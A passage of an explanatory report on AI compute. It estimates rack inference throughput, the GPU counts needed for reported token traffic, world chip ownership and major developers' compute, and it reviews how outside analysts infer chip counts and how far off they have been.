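| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds come from reading all the weights 1,000 times, once for each token of the answer. The rack does this whether it serves one user or hundreds, although for batches under about 100 it can skip some of the experts.

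Prefill leaves the memory nearly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units idle, so operators overlap them. While the rack generates answers for one batch, it uses its spare arithmetic capacity to process the next batch's prompts. Each cycle then takes as long as the memory work or the arithmetic, whichever is longer. With 100 users, a cycle lasts 919 milliseconds and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens per second. With 400 users, it generates 374,000. The memory and arithmetic times are equal at 869 users, where output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users does not change that rate.

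The crossover is approximate. Epoch AI gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 × B in one place and 0.5 × B in the final sum, and using the lower value would move the crossover to about 1,090 users. Prompt length has a larger effect because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the text's length. With 25,000-token prompts, the crossover falls to 130 users.

The study also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the large model's weights. This triples decoding speed at a given batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but only while memory traffic is the bottleneck.

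In theory, this gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second per rack. To find out how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. The predictions fit best when they assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend exchanging data. With these corrections, the estimate falls to about 400,000 tokens per second per rack, or 5,600 per GPU.

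That number is still an extrapolation. The uncorrected model overestimated the benchmark runs fivefold on average, yet the correction lowers the result for a full 72-GPU rack by only about a third. Epoch AI attributes this to the error shrinking at high output, but even the highest-output Kimi runs used far fewer than 72 GPUs.

### From traffic to chip counts

Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Epoch AI interprets this figure as including prompts and assumes eight prompt tokens for each output token, which gives about 130 million output tokens per second. If each rack generates 400,000 output tokens per second, Google would need 325 racks, or about 23,000 GPUs.

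For longer prompts, the number of accelerators needed can be calculated from the study's world totals. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which together hold roughly 3.4 million GPUs. Dividing the total output by these 48,000 racks gives the average output per rack.

| Prompt length (tokens) | World capacity (output tokens per second) | Per rack | GPUs for 130 million output tokens per second |
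|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400,000 | 23,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 75,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 900,000 |

The last row implies far more traffic than Google reports. Writing 130 million tokens per second in answer to 128,000-token prompts means reading nearly 17 billion prompt tokens per second, 14 times Google's total reported traffic. If Google's total stayed at 1.2 billion tokens per second but all of it came from such long requests, 64,000 GPUs would be enough. Most of the extra hardware in the table is needed to read prompts.

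The 23,000 figure is not an estimate of how many chips Google uses, because Google runs its models largely on TPUs and many of its requests are search summaries that a smaller model can write. The calculation also assumes that every rack runs day and night with a full batch, which leaves no spare capacity. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* gives the traditional rule for business computers: plan for 80% utilisation and keep the rest for spikes. Following that rule would raise the count to 29,000. If traffic at the busiest hour were twice the average, the company would need 47,000 GPUs even without that reserve.

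A frontier model would need even more GPUs. In May 2026 Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost almost four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and the same traffic would take nearly 90,000 GPUs.

The long-prompt count is too high because the study assumes that each request is new and the model must read all 128,000 tokens from scratch. But a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, sends mostly the same text at every step. The provider can keep the KV cache from the previous step and skip most of the prefill. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high in agents' work.

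By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's corrected figures, generating 130 million tokens per second would take around 340,000 GPUs instead of 900,000 if the whole prompt is already in the cache. At 35 tokens per second, a user needs a new token every 28.6 milliseconds. After the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, the rack has time to read about 4.1 terabytes. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of that, and the rest covers the caches of about 800 users at 4.5 gigabytes each. The rack therefore generates about 27,800 tokens per second. Speculative decoding would reduce the number of GPUs further.

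### Faster answers need more chips

Providers can also choose how fast each user gets an answer. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calls the speed for one user "interactivity" and the total output per GPU "throughput". Larger batches increase throughput, which largely determines the cost per token, but reduce interactivity.

In measurements from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, with data up to July 2026, a B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro generated 255 tokens per second when each user received 75, again with 8,000-token prompts and speculative decoding. At that rate, 130 million tokens per second would take about 510,000 GPUs, 22 times the 23,000 in Epoch AI's model. In the measured case, the model has about 1.5 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, each user gets at least twice the speed, and the B200s are not in 72-GPU racks. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences,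 but Epoch AI's figure looks like a count for favourable conditions.

Some hardware cannot generate 200 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at that speed at $1.41 per million tokens on B300s, $2.10 on GB300 racks and $5.92 on GB200 racks. AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed. In a test that imitates long coding sessions, none of the four systems with results reached it.

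A provider can speed up decode by splitting the weights among more GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer with more GPUs. In Erdil's model, a dense language model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits and 80 layers runs fastest on 26 H100s, assuming four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond for each hop between neighbouring GPUs. Reading all the weights on one GPU, if they fitted, would take 42 milliseconds per token. With 26 GPUs, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication 2.6, so a user gets about 240 tokens per second. Adding a 27th GPU gains nothing, and adding many more slows the answers down. At the fastest setting, each token takes up to about three times as much chip time as the arithmetic alone requires.

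### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Total computing speed grows at that rate while total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two eventually sets the limit. Demand seems to be growing much faster, since Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View have both risen about tenfold a year.

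These growth rates alone don't show that a shortage is close. Exponential View puts worldwide traffic at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. With eight prompt tokens per output token, that is about 560 million output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion per second, about 36 times as many. If demand grows tenfold and supply 3.4-fold each year, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

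The surplus is theoretical, though, because developers need many of the same chips for training and experiments, and their best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. By May 2026, Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times.

Epoch AI estimated what heavier use would require by looking at software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or around a million output tokens per person per day if prompts average 25,000 tokens. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI daily. If that share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used tokens at the Meta or Apple rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

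The upper figure assumes that typical use reaches a spending limit, yet it is still only two thirds of the 6 billion tokens that the study estimates the chips can write with 25,000-token prompts. Epoch AI warns that the same chips would struggle to meet this demand with 128,000-token prompts, because they could then write only 500 million tokens. But this comparison accounts for the longer prompts only when estimating capacity. They would also reduce demand, because Meta's 60 trillion tokens would include far fewer output tokens.

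Epoch AI thinks a "compute crunch" is likely soon, especially for agents working with long texts, though it calls its demand estimates highly uncertain. It expects prices for large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The tenfold growth in tokens covers models of every size, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for chips is growing more slowly than the number of tokens.

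### The Inference Performance Index

The May study assumed that the model processes each prompt from scratch, so long prompts mostly require computation. When the prompt is cached, memory matters most. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent workloads, criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on simple, single-turn chats. It measures the memory bandwidth and capacity that agents need.

Epoch AI published Li's Inference Performance Index in November 2026. According to iXBT, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model has 262,000 tokens of context in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The score also depends on the chip's support for low-precision arithmetic.

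Li found that serving capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. An analyst who scaled up the mid-2025 capacity by the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit speed would have underestimated capacity a year later by 43%.

The error comes from the mix of chips. Blackwell chips make up half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its inference capacity, so for each unit of peak speed they could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the other chips on average. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ that much in how many users they can serve, if one owns Blackwell chips and the other owns older ones. The gap would be smaller for short chats, which depend less on memory.

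A rack's specifications don't always predict its throughput. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of a GB200 rack, about 1.5 times the memory and the same memory bandwidth. But SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found that it reached up to 2.83 times the throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the larger memory, which allowed the work to be divided in a more efficient way that did not fit on the GB200 rack.

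How operators arrange their chips also matters. They can assign prefill to one group of GPUs and decode to another, and tune each group for its task. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this makes much better use of the hardware without changing its peak FLOP/s, so a monitor who counts only chips and their speeds would miss the gain.

Epoch AI doesn't expect the index to keep rising this much faster than FLOP/s. It expects a gain per GPU of only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, after an eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300. The slowdown may already have begun, since chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock.

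## Who has the world's AI chips, and what do they use them for?

By mid-2026, chip designers had sold accelerators with the combined peak speed of roughly 31 million H100s. This figure multiplies the sales of about 12 million H100 equivalents by mid-2025, implied by Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by an estimated 2.6-fold growth over the following year. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. As recently as January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the world total at just over 15 million.

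These totals cover the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out the chips that Meta designs for itself, which were few in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but most of the stock is so new that this makes little difference.

About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were in operation by then; if it takes two, 12 million were.

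### The owners

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that was TPUs (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and the rest was Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it from AMD. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the top American hyperscalers. SpaceX had about 3% at its two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, which leaves at most about a fifth for neoclouds and everyone else.

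The same five hyperscalers' capital expenditures were $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That sum includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" loosely, assigning chips to a technology company even if outside investors own part of the data centre. Some chips are also rented out twice, because Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of the neocloud CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

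Hyperscalers rent chips to AI developers and other customers, supply them to their own AI labs, and use them to run AI features in their products, such as the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses takes the most compute.

### The five largest developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are Google's and Meta's AI labs. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX bought.

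| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million H100e running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

All five figures are inferred, but OpenAI's is the best supported because the company disclosed its power capacity. For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

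The intervals place SpaceXAI behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median of 635,000 and an upper limit of 787,000, but even that upper limit is below Anthropic's lower limit. SpaceXAI is probably fifth, though its interval overlaps with Meta's.

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap, so these estimates don't establish which had more compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals also overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on cloud compute. Meta's lab probably didn't lead either, because all of Meta's running chips came to about 1.7 million H100e, roughly OpenAI's total, and Meta needed many of them for its social networks.

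Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, and including them could raise it by as much as 25%. Anthropic's figure includes the chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its Claude models, which make up about a tenth of its total. Counting both companies the same way would widen OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

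### Where the rest of the compute went

The five developers together probably had less than half of the world's running AI chips, measured in H100e. They had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million running. If installation took two quarters, the world total would be 12 million, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, and the five developers' share would be about 47%.

One reason is that the largest owners had other profitable uses for their chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes the chips that Google rents to outside companies such as Anthropic, as well as business customers' use of Google's Gemini models. The other half runs search features, advertising and DeepMind's research. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's models and research got 46% of Google's running chips,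 with an interval of 32% to 67%.

Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. These systems are large AI models, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier lab had about half of the company's compute, but describes this estimate as rough.

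Roughly 10 million H100e remain after subtracting what the five developers used. Google's remaining chips account for up to 1.8 million of that, Meta's core business for about 0.8 million and Chinese companies for about a million. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have used another 0.4 million. It is unclear how the other 6 million or so, more than a third of the world's running compute, is used. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, whose size outsiders don't know.

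The leading developers' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. A share of 20% would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. To gain that share, the two companies would have to outbid owners and customers who already use the chips.

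### Rivals rent to each other

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's Memphis data centres, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

The deal has since grown, and Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that payments could reach $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so these chips could switch users again within months.

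Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, is also renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, beginning in October 2026. SpaceX has a smaller contract with Reflection AI, a startup. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Memphis sites, and Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of these remained for SpaceXAI. Google's contract reduces that by about another 280,000 H100e, though SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2.

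SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out computing capacity rather than from its own models, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). The business accounted for $16.4 billion of SpaceX's capital spending that quarter. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX didn't name the customer, but Business Today cites a Bloomberg report that it was Anthropic.

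These contracts are expensive. Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In August 2025, a SemiAnalysis survey found prices of $3.30 to $3.96 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the generation that Google is presumably renting. Rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, but Google would still be paying more than twice the market rate. An analyst who divided Google's payments by the market rate would therefore overestimate the number of GPUs it had rented, putting it at over 200,000.

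### What developers spend

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic spends as much again in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be about $29 billion, or 58% of OpenAI's planned spending, up from 45% the year before. Its share of chips may have grown less than its share of spending, because it bought some capacity at higher prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. SpaceX may have supplied much of that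 capacity.

The figures for 2026 come largely from the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. According to an amended version, Anthropic's spending commitments total about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Details of the largest contracts come from that version and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term |
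|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about $161 billion | five-year leases |
| Google | Google TPUs | about $121 billion | to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 |
| Nscale (a neocloud) | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 |
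| Lambda (a neocloud) | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 |

Only about $70 billion of the $895 billion is due within 12 months, and much of the hardware hasn't been built yet, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic has now.

The Broadcom leases would also make Anthropic less dependent on competitors. It has so far relied on cloud companies, but Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes a programme in which Anthropic obtains chips itself and installs them in rented data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that Amazon and Google are also investors.

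### Experiments, final runs and inference

A developer can move chips between experiments, final training runs and inference as its needs change. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it decides on the split.

OpenAI split its compute about equally between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, which gave R&D roughly 900,000 H100e. R&D had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and has found the same pattern at other developers.

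Anthropic uses even more of its compute for R&D. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending, and free access to Claude at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from just over 50% a year earlier. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could presumably have sold some of this capacity instead of using it itself.

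Accounting categories don't exactly match technical ones. When Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, the chips are doing inference, but Tom's Hardware counts the cost as research. The half of OpenAI's total attributed to inference excludes the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Microsoft controlled those chips, so OpenAI could not have moved them to research on its own.

### From a fleet to a training run, and back

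These divisions matter when inferring the size of a training run from a company's total number of chips. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024. (Another estimate, based on its spending, gives 506,000, close to You's earlier figure of 500,000 GPUs.) At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 386,000 H100s could do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released the following summer, took less compute than GPT-4.5, for which the best guess is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that guess is right, an analyst who assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on its whole fleet for 90 days would have overestimated the run at least 18-fold.

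Allowing for the other uses improves the estimate of a training run's size but still leaves a wide range. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e. If its next final run used between 10% and 40% of that capacity for 90 days, it would take between 2.7 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This fourfold range comes entirely from not knowing how many chips the experiments need.

The size of a training run is also a poor guide to the size of its developer's fleet. The largest run that Meta disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released, and used 32,000 H100s. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024 and owned over 700,000 H100e by the end of that year, so its fleet was about 22 times as large as its biggest known run. At xAI, the ratio was probably less than two. Grok 4's estimated chip-hours correspond to 114,000 H100s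 running for 90 days, and Colossus 1 had about 200,000 GPUs of that generation by February 2025.

A developer's chips are also rarely all in one place or all of one kind. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest known site was Amazon's campus in Indiana, where about 700,000 Trainium2 chips provided the equivalent of 470,000 H100s. That was about 40% of Anthropic's compute, and the rest included Nvidia chips and TPUs at other sites. Unless a developer splits a training run between sites, the run can use at most the chips at its largest site, rather than all the chips the developer has.

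## How do outsiders estimate chip counts, and how wrong can they be?

Few companies publish how many AI chips they sell, own or use, so outsiders infer the numbers from other evidence. They divide a chipmaker's revenue by its prices, split the resulting sales among buyers, convert a developer's power capacity or cloud bill into chips, or study individual data centres in satellite images. Epoch AI uses all four methods and publishes its calculations. Companies have since disclosed a few of the numbers it estimated, which gives some idea of how large the errors are.

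### Revenue divided by prices

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from data-centre computing, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this down by chip, but its executives give enough detail on earnings calls to estimate the split. Epoch AI divides each chip's share of the revenue by an average price.

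The price is the hardest part to estimate, because buyers negotiate privately. Epoch AI combines press reports, analysts' estimates and the cost of parts, and estimates $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system. Nvidia also sells some complete servers, so part of the revenue comes from components other than GPUs.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on outside estimates when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding sales to China. In the last row below, each Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100e.

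| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| All GPUs | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Total in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

Epoch AI had raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures, so the Hopper row is not a fully independent test. Huang also gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue puts it at $126 billion, which would be 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each but only 4.2 million at $30,000. Estimates can also be wrong because of calculation errors, such as a bug listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog* that made Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended and the chip count too low.

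For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI has to estimate both the revenue and the price. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. To estimate the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and applies Broadcom's estimated profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the margin alone can change the chip count by over 40%. Epoch AI's median price for a TPU7x is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

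Amazon keeps its Trainium chips in its own data centres, so outsiders cannot use sales revenue to estimate how many it has. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on two large sites and analysts' views of those sites' share of the total. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed figure, the largest error that a company's disclosure has revealed in this work. The bank Morgan Stanley had come closer a year earlier, when it used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast production of 1.1 million in 2025.

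Estimates of Huawei's chip counts come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000, though the department may have meant only chips made entirely within China. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein were close on the total, but SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the chips to be the more powerful 910C, while Bernstein expected 350,000.

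### Splitting the sales among owners

Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners uses analysts' estimates of each customer's share. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's 19% of the total is about 21% of data-centre revenue.

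Epoch AI then compares these shares with the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen. That seemed unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It made similar small changes for Amazon, Google and Oracle until the shares matched Nvidia's statements.

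Those statements are ambiguous about which buyers they cover. In most quarters Nvidia attributed "approximately 50%" to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta because Meta has no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed "slightly over 50%" to "hyperscalers", which included Meta. A figure of 50% implies that the five largest buyers' share is about 50% if the group includes Meta and about 60% if it doesn't.

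Outsiders have little to test the split against. Meta announced in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it bought 224,000, about a third fewer, and Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan. Epoch AI's median estimate of Meta's Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 is 1.84 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million.

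### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so records of who bought them don't help much. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and converts them to chip counts. It runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

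| Input or result | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed capacity | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding in the disclosure | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Adjustment in case it is facility power | × 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441–2,291 MW** |
| Lag between sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters |
| IT power per unit of server power | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 |
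| **Compute** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25–2.19 million** |

Friar didn't specify whether 1.9 GW was IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, partly because technology companies quote it more often. If the figure was facility power, only 1,360 MW would be left for computing equipment at a typical facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4. That would support roughly 1.2 million H100e, or 1 million at a ratio of 1.7. Epoch AI also favours IT power because assuming facility power gives a "surprisingly low" chip count. This reasoning is partly circular, since it uses an expected answer to choose an input.

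The next step is to work out which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that it keeps its old ones. It also assumes that each year's additions have the same mix as Nvidia's sales. About 1.3 of the 1.9 GW arrived in 2025, as Nvidia was switching from Hopper to Blackwell. Including its share of the power for servers and networks, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, so a megawatt supports 690 H100e. A GPU in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computing as an H100, so a megawatt supports 1,210 H100e. The 1,950 MW would therefore support 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 2.4 million if all were Blackwells. Epoch AI's mix gives about half the power to each, so its estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI corresponds to about 1.1 million actual GPUs.

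This mix depends on the lag between sale and installation: the longer the lag, the larger the share of Hoppers among the chips running in December 2025. The evidence on lags is thin. CoreWeave once reported taking about three months from delivery to earning revenue, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Epoch AI calculates that uncertainty about lags could lower the compute estimate by 17% or raise it by 16%.

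### The check from OpenAI's cloud bill

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. To do this, Epoch AI converted the annual totals into a spending rate at the end of the year, then divided that rate by the hourly rental price of a chip. If spending grew steadily, OpenAI would have been spending about $24 billion a year by December 2025. That would rent 1.9 million H100e at $1.50 per H100e-hour, or 1.4 million at $2. Epoch AI's full calculation gives 1.64 million (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), which is 6% below the estimate from power.

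This also supports reading 1.9 GW as IT power, since 1.64 million is far above what the facility-power reading would give.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The estimate from cloud spending is 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), which is 32% higher than the power estimate of 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000). Rounding power to the nearest 0.1 GW matters more when the total is only 0.6 GW, but it can explain a difference of at most 8%. The prices OpenAI was paying may explain more. H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to just over $2 during 2024. If its spending grew steadily, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, enough to rent roughly 390,000 H100e at $3 an hour. The two estimates would therefore agree if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under older contracts. They would also be closer if most of its spending growth came late in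 2025. Epoch AI uses the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

### Anthropic: two sources that disagree

Anthropic hasn't published its power capacity. The best-known figure comes from a memo by its main competitor, OpenAI, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*; Quartz, 2026). That is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI. A later figure of $7.3 billion for Anthropic's spending raises that share to 45%.

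OpenAI's bias probably doesn't explain the difference. The memo was meant to show investors that OpenAI had far more compute than Anthropic, so OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's figure. Correcting for that would raise the figure, which would make it even harder to reconcile with Anthropic's spending.

One likely explanation is that Anthropic's spending grew quickly during 2025. Tom's Hardware puts its compute costs for the first half at $2.33 billion. If the full-year total was $7.3 billion, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half, more than twice as much. If spending grew at a steady rate, it would have reached about $14 billion a year by the end of December, or nearly 60% of OpenAI's rate. That would account for almost half of the gap between 45% and 74%.

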